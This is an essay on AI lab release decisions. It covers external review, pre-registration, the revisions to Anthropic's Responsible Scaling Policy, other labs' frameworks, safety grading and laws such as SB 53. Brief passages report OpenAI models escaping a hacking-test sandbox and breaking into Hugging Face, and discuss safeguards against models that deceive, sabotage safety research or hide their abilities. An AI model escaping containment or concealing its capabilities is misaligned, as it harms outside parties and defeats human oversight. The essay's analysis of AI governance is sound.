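On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters there but did not analyze the data adequately or act in time (summarized in the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). Several systems, including NASA's, held reports of close calls near the airport.

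The FAA also had an automated system for identifying risky encounters. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), it produced 874 preliminary reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls in that period. The reviewers focused mainly on whether anyone had broken the rules.

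Local controllers had recognized the danger. After a near miss in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing the helicopter route near the airport. The FAA did neither, and members later recalled getting no explanation. They also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because "hotspots" referred to ground movements and did not belong on that kind of chart. Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made the facility look bad. Protecting employees from penalties does little if their managers discourage them from reporting.

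### The business judgment rule

Courts usually examine a company's decision after something has gone wrong, when outcome bias and hindsight bias are hardest to avoid. The business judgment rule offers some protection, because under it US courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless shareholders overcome this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in gathering information, the court generally won't ask whether the decision was wise. Rachlinski (1998), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, sees the rule as one way courts cope with hindsight bias.

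A decision process can be negligent even when the result is good. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union grossly negligent in agreeing to sell the company, even though the price was much higher than its stock market price. They had decided in a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without studying the agreement.

Critics object that the rule also protects poor choices. In the *Caremark* case (1996), a Delaware judge wrote that even a decision that looks "stupid" or "egregious" creates no liability if the directors used a rational process or made a good-faith effort to serve the company. Disney paid its president, Michael Ovitz, about $130 million when he left after 14 months. Under the rule, the courts found Disney's directors not liable, although the trial judge thought their conduct fell well short of best practice.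 A board can also hire advisers and keep careful minutes mainly to protect itself.

Defenders of the rule reply that judges are poor managers, and that directors who feared a lawsuit after every loss would avoid worthwhile risks. Shareholders can tolerate some losses because they can spread their money across many companies. This defense doesn't carry over well to a lab's release decision, because the patients in the closed hospitals never invested in the lab and can't spread the risk of an attack. The rule is a useful guide to what a judge should look at, but it demands too little care when strangers bear the harm.

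Directors also can't rely on the rule if they never tried to learn about a central danger. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A lab's board that never asked for its model's hacking test results would be in a similar position.

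### What separated working reviews from empty ones

The FDA's reviewers can analyze patient data themselves and keep a drug off the market until they are satisfied with it. QinetiQ's staff could also withhold their signature, but they signed without reading the reports, and the planes were already flying. A review is more likely to matter when the reviewers have studied the evidence and the project cannot go ahead without their approval.

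Reviewers also need to assess the danger itself. The NRC's analysts ask what else would have had to fail for an event to become a disaster, while the FAA's reviewers mostly asked whether somebody had broken a rule. Compliance checks can still be useful. The FAA's own rules required a yearly review of the helicopter routes, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had done this at Reagan National. A compliance check would have caught the omission, and the review itself might have identified the danger.

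Warnings are most useful when they reach someone who has to answer them. The Washington controllers knew more about the helicopter route than the officials who rejected their proposals, but nobody had to give them a reason. A public vote like the one on aducanumab makes it much harder for an agency to refuse without explaining why, though it doesn't force the agency to change its mind.

These comparisons rest partly on disasters, so they leave out superficial reviews that weren't followed by an accident. The evidence makes it plausible that these conditions matter, but it can't show how much each one contributes.

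A US AI lab does not need a license comparable to drug approval before it releases a model, so an outside reviewer usually depends on the lab for access and can't stop the launch. There is also less time for review. The FDA normally allows about ten months to review a standard drug application, whereas OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical hacking ability less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule this out.

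AI products also keep changing after they are reviewed. A pill has the same ingredients a year after approval, but a lab can update a model, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards. A review of the original release may then be a poor guide to the product people are using, much as the Nimrod's paperwork described the aircraft as designed, without accounting for how it had aged.

AI also has no reporting system as well established as NASA's, with an independent organization to receive reports and fifty years of experience protecting the people who send them. Labs and governments could build one without any scientific breakthrough. An AI version of precursor analysis would be much harder to build. Engineers know how a reactor's parts depend on one another and how often they break, so the NRC can estimate what would have happened if one more pump had failed. Nobody has a comparable way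 to calculate how close the hospitals came to closing in the imagined release where the criminals gave up.

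## What pre-registration changed in science, and what labs have fixed in advance

A reviewer can hold a lab to a standard only if the lab can't quietly change the standard after seeing its test results. Scientists have the same problem with their own studies, and many now deal with it through pre-registration, which means recording and dating a prediction, test plan or decision rule before anyone sees the results.

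### How flexibility produces false successes

Suppose a company tests a drug that does nothing. By convention, researchers call a result significant if luck alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5% of the time. The company therefore has a 5% chance of a false success if it measures one outcome. If it measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports the best one, the chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

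Researchers can produce false positives without meaning to mislead anyone. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies of effects that did not exist. The simulated researchers could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after looking at the data, adjust for gender, and leave out one of three experimental conditions. Any of these choices can be sensible, but having all four available raised the rate of false positives from 5% to about 61%.

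A lab testing a model similarly has to decide how hard to try to get dangerous answers out of it, which tests count, and how close to a threshold is too close. If the staff decide after seeing the scores, and everyone is hoping to launch, they can find a respectable reason for each lenient choice.

A dated plan limits this, as it does in drug approval, because outsiders can check for changes. Researchers can still run extra analyses, but readers will know those came later.

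### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, whose researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, only two (8%) did.

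Registration may not have caused the whole drop. Over the same decades, ordinary care for heart patients improved, so a new treatment had to work better to show a benefit, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding made no difference to the chance of success. They also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some outcome other than the main one. Without registration, some of those researchers might have presented that benefit as their main finding.

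Psychologists have a stricter form of pre-registration called a registered report. A journal reviews the plan for a study and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

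This comparison doesn't prove cause either, because researchers choose which format to use. They may prefer a registered report for an idea they doubt, and many of the 71 papers repeated earlier studies that someone had reason to question. But even among the registered reports that tested new ideas, only about half supported the first hypothesis, and it is hard to believe that psychologists who write ordinary papers are right 96% of the time.

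Registration also does little if nobody checks it. In the COMPare project, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each paper with those in the trial's registration or protocol, and accepted any change that the paper declared. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to send the journal a correction letter. On average, each paper added more than five undeclared outcomes. The journals published only 23 of the 58 letters.

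These researchers made undeclared changes to their plans, even though they had registered the plans and the journals had endorsed rules against such changes. The register still helped, because outsiders could use it to discover the changes.

### Thresholds as a form of pre-registration

An AI lab does something similar to pre-registration when, before testing a model, it publishes a capability threshold and promises a response. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI.

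A journal that has accepted a registered report will publish it even if the hypothesis fails, so the researchers have less to lose from an unwelcome result. Thresholds give labs no such protection. A lab that finds its model over a threshold may have to delay a launch, and the same lab usually runs the tests and interprets them. The more burdensome the promised response, the stronger the lab's motive to find that the model is below the threshold.

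Labs also have to write thresholds for abilities that no model has yet. A heart researcher in 2005 knew what a heart attack was, but nobody in 2023 knew how to measure whether a model could do an AI researcher's job, so some revision of the thresholds was inevitable.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels.

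The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the company loosened some of its rules. With version 2.0, in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and instead asked staff to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Version 2.0 also turned the threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help) into a "checkpoint", so reaching it would lead to more testing but no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

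Giving up fixed tests made it easier to choose tests after seeing a model's results. But the loss was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 policy had not fully specified any test, as a commenter pointed out on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write.

In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company had models at the level below. Version 2.2 followed on May 14 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which covers model theft, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders such as skilled employees. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting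 past a model's safeguards. Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4.

### What version 3.0 changed

The largest revision came on February 24, 2026. According to Williams and Freund, its main effect was to drop Anthropic's commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic remained committed to its existing ASL-3 protections, but much of what it had planned for more capable models became either a recommendation for the whole industry or a public goal.

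Protecting a model from theft by hostile states, for example, became an industry recommendation, as did making a "strong argument" that AI systems which can automate research won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic put its new goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it says does not contain hard commitments. The company also promised regular risk reports, and it would still delay its most capable models in some circumstances, such as when it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

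Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not established that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the report's highest level of security as "currently not possible".

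The policy also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do useful safety research.

### How Anthropic reworded two thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated AI research three times between February and July 2026.

| Version | Date | What would meet the threshold |
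|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Lower threshold: AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher threshold: AI can dramatically speed up progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as expected without significant AI help |
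| 3.4 | July 2026 | Models could replace the same staff, or progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate ever observed without significant AI help |

Version 3.0 removed the lower threshold, which would have required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic describes the April change as a clarification, because readers had been unsure whether the February wording meant doubling AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. The wording meant AI progress, which is harder to double.

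The July change was more substantial. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Without AI's help they would now improve by only 6, but with it they improve by 12. That is double the rate without AI's help, so it meets the doubling condition in the April version, but the July version would require at least 20 points, double the old rate.

Anthropic's reason for this was that the threshold is supposed to identify the start of a process in which AI speeds up its own development. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at the same pace. The distinction is sensible, but the timing was awkward, because the new wording took effect on July 8 and the company's next risk report assessed its models as of July 15.

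In that report, released in August and covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold. The verdict was close under the stricter wording, so the April wording could have produced a different one.

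Version 3.3, in May 2026, made the biological threshold easier to meet in one way and harder in another. In version 3.0, the threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. A weapon as damaging as COVID-19 is now enough, but the model must be able to substitute for scarce expertise that a well-funded team would otherwise have to get from one of a few hundred leading specialists. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the expertise requirement leaves out other ways a model could help. He accepts the new wording for automated research, although he finds it harder to follow.

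### The dispute over version 3

Critics think Anthropic changed its rules as they began to constrain it. The dates partly support this view. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automated research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks later.

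In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. He thinks the old safety levels were valuable because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise. Under the new policy, Anthropic both makes the argument for safety and decides whether it is strong enough, and he writes that a company that badly wants to release a model can always convince itself.

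Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because the early thresholds were badly designed. They were written as if a clear line separated safe models from dangerous ones. In practice there was a wide gray zone, in which the company could not show that the risk was low or persuade anyone else that it was high.

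Karnofsky also argues that the old policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down, which could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments as a result. He rejected waiting until the last moment to change the policy, partly because he thought a late change would send a worse signal to competitors.

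Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to prefer it on balance. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they think it is better for the company to be honest about a constraint than to leave a promise in place that it won't keep. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's explanation is convincing for the thresholds, since its own staff could not tell whether a model had crossed them. That justifies rewriting the thresholds, but Anthropic also dropped the response to a model crossing them. Its case for doing that rests mostly on competition, which it had anticipated from the start. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. The next version extended this exception to any rival about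 to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the automated-research threshold, a judgment it based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The disclosure fits Karnofsky's prediction that a lab will be more candid when candor has milder consequences. It also fits the critics' complaint, because meeting the threshold no longer obliged Anthropic to stop anything. The legal duty not to mislead investors may explain the disclosure just as well.

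Then, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company could evidently still pause after dropping its old commitment, but a pause that a company chooses is harder to judge than one its policy requires, because no earlier rule fixed when it should begin or what would justify ending it.

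### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has revised its thresholds too. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk, including a model's ability to persuade people. The April 2025 version removed persuasion from the list, and OpenAI said it would handle that risk through other policies. The new version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

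That exception resembles the one in Anthropic's 2024 policy. OpenAI promises to announce when it uses its version, which is useful to outsiders.

Google DeepMind made its commitments conditional a year before Anthropic did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described the safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a risk much like the one OpenAI had removed from its framework five months earlier. Revisions can tighten a policy as well as loosen it, and labs can respond to similar evidence in opposite ways.

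The three companies faced the same competition, which supports Anthropic's claim that a promise to act alone is hard to keep. As a result, none of them offers outsiders an unconditional rule for the most dangerous models.

### Telling learning from moving the target

A lab that never revised its thresholds would be judging new models by rules written in 2023, before anyone had imagined those models. But outsiders need a way to tell whether a lab revised a threshold because it had learned something or to avoid failing the old one. It would help to know when the lab made the change, who approved it, and whether the lab also published the result under the old threshold.

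The date of a rule change matters most in relation to the lab's own test results. A change made before anyone has tested the next model is unlikely to be a reaction to its scores. A model's public release date is a poor guide to when the lab first saw scores, because staff may have seen early results months earlier. A lab should therefore say what it knew about its coming models when it changed the rule.

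A lab is less likely to change its safety policy for convenience if the change needs approval from people who don't gain from a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is better than leaving the decision to the team with a launch date, but nobody outside the company's structure has to agree.

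The verdict under the old rule is the hardest of the three to explain away. If a model passes under both wordings, the revision made no difference to that release. If it passes only under the new wording, the lab has to explain why the old rule was wrong. Publishing both verdicts also protects a lab with good reasons for a late change, since some faults in a threshold become obvious only when a model gets close to it.

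By these standards, the May 2025 change to ASL-3 security looks worst. Anthropic made it eight days before the standard took effect. Karnofsky writes that some people at the company had believed the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorized access, and that providing it in the time available would have been unrealistic. Anthropic disclosed the change, but the reasons it gave concerned whether the protection was necessary. Outsiders also needed to know whether the company could have met the original standard.

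Version 3.0 does better, because Anthropic had published its verdict on Opus 4.6 under the old threshold two weeks before removing that threshold. A verdict on the same models under the April text would be the useful comparison for the July 2026 rewording. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* at least has a section on how the thresholds had changed since the previous report.

OpenAI's case is still developing. The company rewrote its framework at a suspicious time, when its models were at or near the Critical thresholds. But it publicly placed Astra at Critical, so outsiders can compare what the April 2025 version required at that level with what the company then did.

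A lab can keep an old target next to the result without much difficulty. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online and provides marked-up comparisons with the previous version for some of them, though its list has none for version 3.0. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* does better. It preserves the original text of a February 2026 goal, which was to build an internal method of defeating Anthropic's own safeguards that worked at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. The entry includes the target date of January 1, 2027, how Anthropic planned to measure success, and its statement that it reached the goal on October 6. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can see that it did not change the goal after getting the result.

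## What labs publish about their release decisions

Outsiders can compare a lab's target with its result only if the lab publishes both. Even then, they may not learn why the lab released a model, because test scores and risk ratings are only part of the reason. The lab would also have to explain why the benefits justified the remaining risk, and why it didn't delay the launch or limit it to fewer users.

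### Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report describes the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. The first came out in February. The second came out on August 14 and is 186 pages long, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

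A new model could be in use for months before the next report, so the policy also requires some analyses between reports. When Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. If it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it must do the same within 30 days.

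Anthropic has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It also has to make a risk-benefit determination, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk, and why.

In its February report, Anthropic rated all four of the risks it examined as low or very low. It concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because that work kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as informing the world about AI. This is an argument for Anthropic to keep building advanced models, but it doesn't explain why the company should release a particular model this month instead of later. The same argument could support almost any release that the company rated as low-risk.

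The policy requires risk reports to cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It doesn't require them to cover hacking, the danger in the imagined release. Anthropic deals with hacking in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements.

Anthropic promises to review whether its past decisions still appear reasonable, but only for certain internal deployments, not for its public releases.

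Anthropic must explain more when it considers the risk from the whole industry high and goes ahead partly because its rivals pose similar risks anyway. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### When outsiders review the reports

Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review of its risk reports, but version 3.4 rarely requires it. A report needs outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and its public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of any report.

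The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If it judged its models to be just below the threshold, it could remove important evidence from the public report without triggering a compulsory review. The trust could still request a review, but Mowshowitz points out that it did not do so for the August report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts external review first among the things that would settle the questions the August report raised.

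Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met the automated-research threshold, which may lead to an outside review. The policy will require one if Anthropic's next report, due by mid-February 2027, covers models over the threshold and has serious redactions.

The trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with its staff. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, and the company asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must protect confidential information but are otherwise free to criticize the report and the company.

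The main weakness of the outside review is its timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the board and the trust see it, and reviewers get it within a week of when the board and the trust do. By then, customers may have been using the models for months. Reviewers can show that Anthropic argued its case badly, but they can't delay a release. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust conduct theirs.

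Anthropic went beyond the minimum when it let METR examine the February report's section on automated research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version after the review and promised a further review if the update contained significant unexpected changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the public evidence separately from a private supplement from Anthropic, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's word.

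The yearly third-party check covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it can still uncover weak evidence if those procedures require good tests. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. A model tested without these techniques may look less capable than it is, although Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. The current policy contains much less detail about how to run tests, so a procedural check would have fewer rules for catching the same mistake.

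### What other developers disclose

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI commits to publishing "our reasoning for the deployment decision" for major deployments, along with the scope and results of its tests (quoted in Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). This is more useful to outsiders than Anthropic's company-wide determination. But the framework also lets OpenAI's leaders make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, and outsiders would need to know when that had happened.

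Google DeepMind's framework does not commit the company to publishing test results. Stelling and colleagues note that the company aims to alert officials only when a model crosses one of its critical thresholds and could significantly endanger the public. It is also unclear who at Google DeepMind can stop a release without its executives' agreement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

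Meta describes the risks more specifically. Its framework sets out scenarios, such as a model breaking into a well-protected corporate network without human help, and lists the abilities a model would need for each. Outsiders can then ask whether Meta's tests measured those abilities, even if they can't see how the company weighed the results.

xAI has a framework but no procedure that connects its thresholds to release decisions, the Future of Life Institute found. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having promised to share test results. A draft of its framework had included specific thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. The final version, published a month after Grok 4 came out, left those thresholds out.

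As of June 2026, three leading Chinese developers, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had published no framework. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, had promised one at an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Chinese companies work under national rules that put less emphasis on public documents, so the lack of a framework doesn't show that they decide carelessly. But it leaves outsiders with little basis for judging them. Z.ai did answer the institute's questionnaire, and Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

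France's Mistral also made the Seoul promise but has not published a framework. It has signed a European code that requires it to send one to regulators, so officials in Brussels may be able to read a policy that isn't public.

### Grading the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and governance. Within each area, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A framework scored 0% for not mentioning a criterion and 100% for treating it in an exemplary way. Firm promises scored higher than statements that a company "may" do something.

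Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot just by copying their competitors.

Companies did relatively well at explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Six, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, scored 75% on that criterion. They did much worse on independent checks. Seven companies scored zero for internal audits, and all 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 gives external reviewers more freedom to publish, which partly addresses the last criterion.

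These grades measure only what companies promise. A company can score high even if it breaks its generous promises, and a company that tests carefully scores low if it promises little. xAI scored 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks, even though it had released Grok 4 without a model card.

The study also doesn't measure whether the promised process is good. A company could score well for clearly defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The imagined lab that ran fifty hacking tests with the internet switched off might also score well if it described the tests in detail.

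The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the grading study. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and they published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores so that readers can check them.

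### Grading conduct

The *AI Safety Index* tries to grade what companies do as well as what they promise. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts gave nine companies grades from A to F in six areas. They used public evidence collected up to June 3 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. The index has 37 indicators but no fixed weights within each area, so each expert decided how to weigh them. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

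The risk assessment grade comes closest to measuring decision quality. It depends on how a company tested its current flagship models, including whether it tried hard to bring out dangerous abilities and whether it let outsiders test the models before release.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues: score for the framework | Future of Life Institute: risk assessment | Future of Life Institute: overall |
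|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D- | F |
| Z.ai | No framework | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

Google DeepMind and Meta scored almost the same on their promises, but the experts thought Google DeepMind assessed its models considerably better. The comparison is rough because some companies revised their frameworks between the two studies.

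The overall grade is less useful for judging release decisions because it mixes process with results. One area covers current harms, including safety incidents and how companies responded to them. A lab could lose points for an incident it could not have foreseen, and experts who knew about the incident might also grade its testing more harshly. The grade also depends on whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A company could reject that call and still make careful decisions about today's models.

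The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It often can't tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, so its grades for conduct partly reflect how much companies disclose.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish a safety framework, according to Fortune (2026). They must follow the framework and not mislead people about whether they do. It has to address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

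SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new frontier model. The developer must publish a justification for any material change to its framework, but it doesn't have to explain why it decided to release a model. It has no general duty to keep a record of how it reached a decision, though if it redacts a document, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

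The public also learns little about near misses under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but to a state office rather than the public. The duty mainly covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but the law didn't require it to, partly because the break-in happened during a safety evaluation.

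New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter. It would have required developers to keep detailed records of their tests and banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, which requires developers to publish a policy but not their reasons for a release.

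The European Union asks labs for much more information, but most of it is not made public. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

A company that signs the code's safety chapter has to send regulators a report on each model it covers. The report must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company must keep its documentation for at least ten years. Of the three sets of rules, the EU's comes closest to requiring a record of how well a company made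 its decision. But companies have to publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so most outsiders can't use that record to judge a lab.

Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises separate from their legal duties. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If it published a risk report late, it would break its own policy but not necessarily the law.

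### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of SB 53 involved an alleged breach of process with no known harm. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused the company of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had classified GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project said that this rating required safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only if a model rated High for cybersecurity could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

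OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the wording in the system card, which came out with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the original wording was clear. Anyone can read the framework and judge whether it was. Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it should have clarified the rule before deciding on a release that depended on it.

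The other disagreement is harder for outsiders to settle. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project argued that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

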